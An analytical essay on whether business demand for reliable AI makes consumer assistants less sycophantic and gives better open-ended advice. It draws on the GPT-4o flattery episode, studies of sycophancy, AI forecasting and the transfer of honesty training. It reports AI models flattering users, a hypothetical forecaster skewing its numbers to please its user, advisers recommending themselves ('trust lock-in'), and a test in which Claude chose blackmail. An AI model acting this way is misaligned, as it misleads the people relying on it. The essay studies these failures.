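The Alphabet row covers the whole company because its 2025 accounts did not separate Gemini's sales to businesses from its sales to consumers. Advertisers, which are also businesses, pay for most of what consumers get from Google, so Google's revenue depends more on consumers' attention than the table suggests.

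OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenues are hard to compare. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion, but Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) points out.

Business customers do not seem to have chosen OpenAI for candor. Friar credited the growth to research and products for coding, cybersecurity and office agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) mentions new models, lower prices and agents that automate work.

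### Why a vendor might sell two versions

Suppose a company earns $5 billion a quarter each from businesses and consumers. A more agreeable model would raise consumer revenue by 2%, but businesses would trust it less and spend 3% less. These percentages are invented to illustrate what happens when the company can separate its customers.

| What the company sells | Change in consumer revenue | Change in business revenue | Total |
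|---|---|---|---|
| A candid model to everyone | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| An agreeable model to everyone | +$100 million | −$150 million | −$50 million |
| An agreeable model to consumers and a candid one to businesses | +$100 million | $0 | +$100 million, minus the cost of a second version |

If the company could sell only one model, its business customers would protect everyone else from flattery, but that protection depends on the revenue split. At OpenAI's 60/40 split at the start of 2026, the gain and the loss would both be $120 million, so the company would have no financial reason to prefer either model. The protection also disappears if a second version costs less than the extra consumer revenue it brings in, which is $100 million a quarter in the table.

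A company can offer consumers and businesses different versions of a model without spending much. ChatGPT ran on a custom version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Willison (2025) notes, and OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. Software companies that connected to GPT-4o directly could choose a dated version that did not change. Changing only the system prompt costs even less, since a developer can rewrite it in an evening without retraining the model.

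ChatGPT users can also choose a personality, and in November 2025 OpenAI added one called "Candid", which it described as direct and encouraging. This helps people who already want frankness, but someone convinced of a bad plan has less reason to pick it. The default setting therefore probably matters more.

Consumer products also have their own commercial goals. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents advertising as a way to reach people who are close to a decision, such as what to buy. More conversations create more chances to show an ad, and subscriptions bring in money only while people keep renewing them. Georgetown Law's brief *What Would It Take for AI Companies to Reduce AI Sycophancy Risks?* (2025) recommends that companies separate revenue goals from decisions about model safety and stop paying executives for design choices that keep users at the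 expense of safety. The brief expresses doubt that companies will do this voluntarily.

Most consumers don't pay, which limits what a company can afford to give them. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and just over 100 million subscribers in late 2026, so more than nine in ten used it for free. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it switched free users to a smaller model when they reached their limit. A smaller model usually has less knowledge. It can still be as candid as a larger one, as shown by the small model that rarely guessed on the Omniscience test, but a developer has to train it to acknowledge the gaps in its knowledge.

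### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025 OpenAI was selling to both enterprises and consumers, and it still released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good responses. It then has the model write many answers, scores each one with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

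A small example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.80 on the main signal and pleases 60% of users, while a flattering one scores 0.70 and pleases 75%. If user approval makes up a share w of the total reward, the frank reply wins when

0.80(1 − w) + 0.60w > 0.70(1 − w) + 0.75w,

which means when w is below 40%. A change that gives approval a weight of 15% leaves the frank reply ahead. Three such changes give it 45%, and training starts to favor flattery, even though each of them would have passed a separate test.

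OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' ratings and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

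In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong (*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*).

Having business customers did not prevent the mistake, which is evidence against automatic spillover. The test is imperfect, though. Businesses brought in 40% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026 and probably less in April 2025, so a company that depended on them more might have been more careful. Companies that used a dated snapshot of GPT-4o were also unaffected, so they had little reason to complain.

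OpenAI made the correction quickly, but its account never mentions business customers. It attributes the new urgency to the number of people who had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also notes that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT every week. That gives OpenAI a reason to offer more personalities, but not necessarily to make ChatGPT more candid.

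### What changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to hold back models that behaved badly, even when users liked them. In its GPT-5 report that August, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies in a test on live traffic were 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The improvement was therefore nearly as large for free users as for paying ones.

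Users then complained that GPT-5 was cold. OpenAI made it warmer and said its internal tests found no increase in sycophancy. If those tests were sound, a developer can give users the warmth they want without adding false agreement, and the conflict between what consumers enjoy and what they need is smaller than it looks.

OpenAI's written rules are a weaker safeguard. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. It said this was because more capable models need judgment in situations that no instruction covers. A company with no business customers could make the same change.

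None of these changes came with a public statement that enterprise buyers had asked for them. Buyers may still have had influence, since companies rarely explain all their reasons and a large bank can make its demands in private. But the documented sequence is a consumer scandal, then a new test, then a better consumer product.

### Do people want to be flattered?

If consumers prefer flattery, companies have a lasting incentive to provide it, and any push toward reliability from business customers has to overcome that incentive. Results from two large sets of experiments seem to conflict on whether consumers do prefer flattery.

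*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed people's actions. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. It consisted of 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

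They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, participants read about a conflict and saw either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the second, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other did so less often.

| After talking to the flattering chatbot about their own conflict, compared with the other one | Difference |
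|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the replies' quality | 9% higher |

People also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A company that measured only satisfaction and return visits would conclude that the flattering chatbot was better. Cheng and colleagues therefore worry that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

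Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest $1,000, how much to give a stranger, and what a household owes in tax. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either on their own or after a few minutes with a chatbot, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

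The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, but it still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without AI, their average decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices vary). The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

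This is probably because a slanted adviser can still be informative. If someone leaning toward stocks hears three arguments for stocks and two against, the two against may be new to them. The ordinary chatbot also reduced errors on questions with a right answer. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less, which fits the idea that experienced users expect some flattery and discount it.

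Extra flattery removed most of this benefit. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user, and people with opposite leanings ended up about as far apart as those who had decided alone. The more sycophantic chatbot also left people more confident in their decisions on questions of preference than the ordinary chatbot did.

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot. They rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance. Model quality mattered more. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 rather than the older GPT-4o.

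### How both results can be true

Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred roughly the level of flattery in commercial models over much less, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred roughly that level over much more. People may like a moderate amount of flattery, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to that amount.

They also asked about different things. Someone working out the tax on a bonus wants the correct number, but someone who has fallen out with a sister may want comfort as much as advice, and nobody can look up who was right. Participants in the second study asked for AI help more often on questions with a right answer and less often on moral ones. A consumer assistant gets both kinds of question, so the same person might want frankness on one and reassurance on another.

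The studies also measured harm against different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more critical one, so their results don't show that people would have behaved better without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann included people who decided alone, and found that ordinary AI advice helped. An assistant can therefore be worse than a candid one but still better than no assistant.

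A third experiment addresses a weakness in the first. Most of the human judgments that Cheng and colleagues used for comparison came from Reddit, where people like to argue, so the models may have looked more sycophantic than they would beside ordinary advisers. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared a model with ordinary people instead. Participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after chatting with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant, or nobody.

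ChatGPT affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never challenged anyone outright, but human advisers did so only 3% of the time. Participants noticed that the AI was more sycophantic but still rated it much more trustworthy. Donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

The model also gave different advice depending on how the researchers asked. When asked directly to make the decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Some of that difference is reasonable, since it was the participant's money and an adviser should take their wishes into account. But a participant would not have learned that the model gave the full amount when it had nobody's preference to consider.

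### Has business demand made models less sycophantic?

If reliability spilled over strongly from enterprise products to consumer assistants, sycophancy should have fallen as business revenue grew. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, statistically indistinguishable from no change.

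The flat trend is good news for anyone who feared a race toward flattery, but it gives little support to the fifth premise, because business demand could have pushed sycophancy down while consumer demand pushed it up by the same amount. The trend also covers only one kind of sycophancy, in first replies about economic decisions, so it doesn't contradict the large drop OpenAI measured between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in its own users' conversations.

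Paying for more computing doesn't seem to make a model more candid either. The researchers ran three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, which determine how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The balance of arguments moved by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. A law firm that pays for the highest setting might get more accurate answers from a model that still agrees with it just as much.

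Their data also include replies from ChatGPT itself, alongside replies from models they reached through the interface that software companies use. They report that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as consumer products like ChatGPT. This is close to a comparison of the two markets, but they had told their chatbot to have a friendly conversation in order to imitate a consumer product, and a bank would write different instructions.

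Researchers could test this directly by asking one model the same questions through its free app, paid app, workplace plan and developer API. For each question, one simulated user would lean toward the right answer and another toward the wrong one. Researchers would run the test first with memory off, then with it on, since OpenAI found that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. They could also swap the system prompts between versions to see whether any difference came from the prompts or from post-training.

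Such a test would be affordable, needing only about 900 questions for each version to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the consumer version gave in to 20% of false claims and the workplace version to 15%. To find out whether candor spreads, they would have to repeat the test with each new release and check whether improvements in the workplace version later appeared in the free consumer version.

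## Does demand for correct answers extend to open-ended judgment?

The owner of a small bakery chain could ask an AI assistant whether a lease rule exists, how much the chain will sell next year, and whether doubling its size is a worthwhile goal. The argument's sixth premise is that buyers who reward good answers about the lease will also get good advice about the goal. Most of the evidence so far comes from work where someone can eventually check the answer against a source such as a law report or a patient's later diagnosis.

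### What wise advice would require

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom as a set of strategies for solving problems that analysis can't handle. Analysis might fail because two goals conflict and have no common scale, as when the owner weighs profit against time with her children. It might also fail because reaching a goal may change what she wants. She may be unable to list the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities, or the situation may be unlike anything in her experience.

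People cope with such problems using rules of thumb, stories and formal methods, which often conflict. "Put family first" and "expand while credit is cheap" would lead the bakery owner to opposite decisions. Johnson and colleagues therefore focus on metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. It includes noticing which facts are missing, choosing between conflicting rules, and watching for signs that a choice is going wrong. It also includes intellectual humility, an awareness of what one does and doesn't know. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history.

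Open-ended judgment goes beyond candor. A candid assistant will tell a shop owner if it doubts an expansion plan, but it also needs good judgment to think of asking who will run the new shops.

| | Checking a citation | Forecasting next year's sales | Advising whether a goal is worth having |
|---|---|---|---|
| What settles the question | The cited document | The accounts | Nothing that everyone would accept |
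| How long that takes | Minutes | A year or more | Possibly forever |
| Why two experts might disagree | One of them misread it | They weigh the evidence differently | They may also value different things |

### Why the demand might extend

People already pay for judgment. Executives hire strategy consultants, investors pay fund managers, and governments commission reports from firms such as Deloitte. Optimists in online discussions of alignment conclude from this that ordinary incentives will produce wise AI advisers too. But clients may be able to hold an adviser to account only for factual errors, such as the invented references in Deloitte's report for the Australian government.

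A better argument is that admitting uncertainty might be a general habit. If a law firm's demands lead a developer to train a model to say "I'm not sure this case supports you", the same model might also tell the bakery owner that it isn't sure about her plan. Researchers have begun to test whether training carries over in this way.

Forecasting is another way to earn trust in open-ended judgment. A forecaster who answers hundreds of questions about the near future builds a record anyone can inspect, and a buyer might reasonably trust that forecaster on questions nobody can check yet.

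### Forecasting, the middle case

Forecasts about the near future are harder to check than citations but easier than life goals, because the answer doesn't exist yet but soon will. Honest forecasts are also easy to reward. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a rival bakery has a 70% chance of closing this year. A forecaster who reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Reporting either 50% or 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, so the forecaster does worse by understating or overstating their confidence.

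AI has become very good at forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and acknowledges that comparisons with them become less reliable over time.

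Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more recent comparison between its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
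| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far from statistically significant, although four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a buyer can't assume that a typical bot is as good as the best.

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, disputes the institute's claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though in practice they work in teams and update often. It also points out that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the outcome, but an independent analysis supports its concern that models copy market prices. Dominus (2026) examined 527 ForecastBench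 entrants in August and found that 442 did worse than the market price available to them and that none did better after a correction for running so many tests.

A forecaster that repeats the market price can earn a good score without telling the buyer anything new. It is like the banker in Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory, who looks competent by predicting what everyone already expects. Some AI forecasts do contain new information, though. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than market prices, but averaging its forecasts with those prices gave better forecasts than the prices alone. The bakery owner has no market price for next year's bread sales, so an AI forecaster could be useful to her even if it never beats a market. But comparing the forecaster with markets doesn't test how well it does on questions like hers, which have no market price.

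### Who is buying AI forecasts?

Companies have started to sell AI forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) asked a system from FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and gave an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. A system from a rival, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong in the same way. Nobody can score the forecasts for 14 years, and FutureSearch's fee doesn't depend on the result.

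Traders get an answer much sooner. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Profits are harder to fake than a good impression, but people at a conference are less likely to mention their losses than their gains. Some of these profits also came from betting directly on the forecasts, which doesn't require a customer to recognize good judgment.

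A public record of forecasts can help customers who don't trade. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts and reasoning from three companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, alongside experts' median forecasts. It also tracks which questions have resolved.

A customer would struggle to build such a record alone. Suppose one forecaster's probabilities are typically five percentage points from the true chance and another's are 15 points away, on questions close to toss-ups. The customer would need results from about 390 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the bakery owner asks each year whether sales of each of her 20 products will rise the next year, collecting that many results will take almost 20 years.

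### From a forecast to a decision

Even an accurate forecast falls short of advice. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) argues that decision makers find a single probability hard to use because they also need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, thinks AI can help by answering many such questions quickly.

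The most useful forecasts for a decision are conditional. The bakery owner wants to know her chance of reaching a profit target if she expands, and her chance if she doesn't. But she can do only one of these, so she will see only one result.

Suppose the honest forecasts are 60% if the owner expands and 65% if she stays small. A sycophantic tool that has picked up her enthusiasm for expanding reports 60% and 40%. She expands, so she can score only the 60% forecast, which was honest. The tool could give advice like this for years and keep an excellent record. She could test the other forecast by sometimes choosing at random, but few people would do that with a decision this important.

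### The argument from feedback

In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden separates AI that helps people understand the world from AI that helps them build things. Understanding includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, while building includes programming, biology research and robotics. He says building usually provides better feedback, is better suited to precise mathematical models, divides more easily into specialized parts and is less affected by political bias, though he allows for exceptions to all four.

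If progress depends on feedback, strategy advisers should be harder to improve than coding tools, because a company can test code by running it but has no comparable test for strategic advice. Forecasting is a good test of this argument because it belongs to "understanding", yet AI forecasters caught up with professionals in about two years. This supports Finnveden's claim that feedback matters, but suggests that the speed of progress depends more on how soon answers arrive than on the subject.

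He draws a similar boundary himself. AI can generate and score huge numbers of questions about tomorrow's newspaper, so short-range forecasters can learn directly from results. For events one to 12 months away, there is less data, but developers can still learn which kinds of reasoning tend to work. Beyond a year, he expects no results to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback, guided by what worked over shorter periods. Nobody knows whether the reasoning that best predicts the next quarter also works for the next decade. Developers could test this by training a model only on old text and asking it about events that have since happened, but removing every trace of later information is surprisingly difficult.

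Finnveden advises people who fund or build such tools to "avoid building stuff that others will build better", such as general AI agents, which industry has huge incentives to develop. He would rather support work such as finding out which arguments help people reach the truth when they can't easily check it. His advice depends on the market leaving some of this work undone. Companies have since done a good deal of it, at least in forecasting.

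Finnveden also sees a problem with demand, since many organizations could have adopted careful forecasting by humans but few have. He suspects that this is because professional cultures change slowly and forecasting skill alone doesn't let an outsider beat experienced professionals, and he thinks AI will spread more easily. But he also warns that people may welcome a powerful new method while they expect it to confirm their beliefs, then oppose it once they learn that it won't. For example, a board could buy an AI strategy adviser expecting it to agree with them, then cancel the contract after its first unwelcome answer.

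### Does rewarding helpfulness produce persuasion?

Owen Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden extend the argument to conceptual research in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026). This work might consist of clarifying an idea, and it is hard to tell whether a clarification makes things clearer or is just satisfying to read. The easiest training signal for developers to collect is whether people find the output helpful. But people judge this poorly at the time, so training could reward persuasive answers over true ones. They expect few such problems with forecasting.

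The weakest step is the assumption that developers will rely on quick human approval. They could ask experts to spend a week on each answer, though this would cost far more. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden also concede that most tools can become fairly useful without solving the problem, because the underlying models already make generally sensible judgments. They expect difficulty when developers try to make the tools very good. A bakery owner might therefore get advice as sensible as a well-read friend's, while the market does little to improve it further.

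Some evidence supports the step from approval to persuasion. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings probably contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o. But people don't always choose the adviser who agrees with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency, along with advice from three chatbots.

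| Chatbot's advice | Share who would most like to ask it |
|---|---|
| Opposite decision, argued from the person's own values | 40% |
| Decision that fits the person's values, argued from those values | About 31% |
| Decision that fits the person's values, argued from other values | About 29% |

The most popular chatbot recommended the option that seemed to conflict with the person's values, which suggests there may be a market for advisers that disagree with their users. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from a questionnaire, so some participants may already have favored the option the chatbot recommended. The result also fits the worry that a chatbot that knows someone's values can make either decision sound like their own idea. The experiment does not show that the advice was good.

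The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the chatbots new tasks, and they became more interested in the chatbot that matched both their values and their decision. Participants chose no chatbot 38% of the time when the task was to act on their behalf, compared with 12% when it was only to give advice. Companies increasingly buy agents that act, which may favor AI that agrees with its users over AI that offers a useful second opinion.

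Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden warn of another problem, "trust lock-in", in which an early, mediocre adviser could win many users and then recommend itself over better rivals. A citation checker that did this would lose customers as soon as someone compared its results with the sources, but no such comparison exists for advice about goals.

### Does trained honesty carry over?

If honesty learned on checkable tasks carried over to everything else, the lack of feedback would matter much less. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal unethically, such as by blackmail, then compared different kinds of extra training.

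| Extra training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations | 15% |
| Similar situations, with replies that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a person on an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The last kind of training used about a tenth as much text as the two above it and looked much less like the test. The model trained on it also did best overall on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the training worked because it taught the model why some actions are better than others.

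This is evidence that good conduct can carry over to unfamiliar situations. But the model was trained on open-ended advice and tested on clear-cut conduct, whereas the sixth premise requires a transfer from checkable facts to open-ended advice. Nearly everyone agrees that the model shouldn't blackmail anyone, so the test had a widely accepted right answer. It didn't measure whether the model gave people wiser advice.

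The standard of good advice also came from Anthropic rather than from enterprise buyers. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the company's constitution. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. Enterprise buyers may have given Anthropic a reason to invest in the work.

A broader assessment from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), is more pessimistic. It says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and found that only some carried over, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens.

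What a model learns from an example can depend on what it has read before. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had two models read documents describing different sets of principles, then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models ended up with different values. A developer that trains a model to correct lawyers' citations therefore can't assume that it will learn to be honest in general, because it might only learn to be careful with citations.

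Training against a specific fault works better when researchers can measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because they have public benchmarks, and contrasted them with tasks that humans can't easily supervise.

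### Does calibration carry over?

Several studies have trained models to state their confidence on one kind of question and then tested them on another.

The largest jump between subjects was from mathematics to general facts. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small model that learned calibration only from mathematics problems. On obscure factual questions, its calibration rivaled that of much larger models, although it rarely knew the answers. So a model can learn to recognize what it doesn't know without learning the subject. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) measures something closer to candor, namely how well a model's stated confidence matches its underlying uncertainty. Training one model on a single set of factual questions raised its average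 score on this measure across ten sets from 0.60 to 0.84.

Other results show limits. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), models trained on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia also improved on medical and legal questions, but by less. Learning to rate their confidence in one answer did not reliably help them decide which of two answers they were more confident about. This is worrying for advice, which often consists of comparing two options. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that signals of confidence transferred best between tasks that require similar thinking.

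None of these studies tested contested questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that its experiments don't cover subjective advice, and that users may trust a precise number too much even when a model is well calibrated on average. Contested questions are hard to test partly because researchers need right answers to measure calibration, and a question like "Is growth worth less time with my children?" has none that everyone would accept.

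Researchers could test a related ability, such as estimating how much people disagree, although the people surveyed could all be wrong. If a panel of 100 experienced business owners would split 60 to 40 on the bakery question, a response that presents the answer as obvious is overconfident about how much they agree, which researchers can measure.

### What a customer could see in a year

Suppose the bakery owner signs a one-year contract for an AI adviser. Johnson and colleagues argue that a test of wisdom has to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome, since people may like an answer for the wrong reasons. The owner can run several such tests within the year, but a weaker adviser could pass any single one.

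| What she could try | Good sign | How a weaker adviser could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the same plan twice, sounding keen once and doubtful once | The advice stays the same | Give everyone the same bland advice |
| Leave out an important fact | It asks for the fact | Ask a long list of questions every time |
| Ask what would change its advice, then supply that | The advice changes | Change the advice whenever she adds anything |
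| Request forecasts that resolve within months | They score well | Repeat what everyone already expects |

She can make the tests harder to pass by combining them. For example, she could also check that the advice stays the same when she adds an irrelevant fact, or that it changes when she describes a plainly better plan. This would take her a few afternoons and expose a crude flatterer. But if many customers used the same tests, vendors would train for them, and an adviser could learn to ask thoughtful questions and express tasteful doubt without making better recommendations.

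Judging the adviser by results would take much longer. Suppose 60% of a company's major decisions turn out well without the adviser and 70% do with it, a very valuable improvement. The company would need about 140 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At four major decisions a year, that would take 35 years, but the company has to decide whether to renew the contract after one year.

Even 35 years of results wouldn't settle whether doubling the chain was a worthwhile goal. After running a large company for that long, the owner may have come to love it and be grateful to the adviser who encouraged her. If she had stayed small, she might have been just as grateful for the opposite advice.
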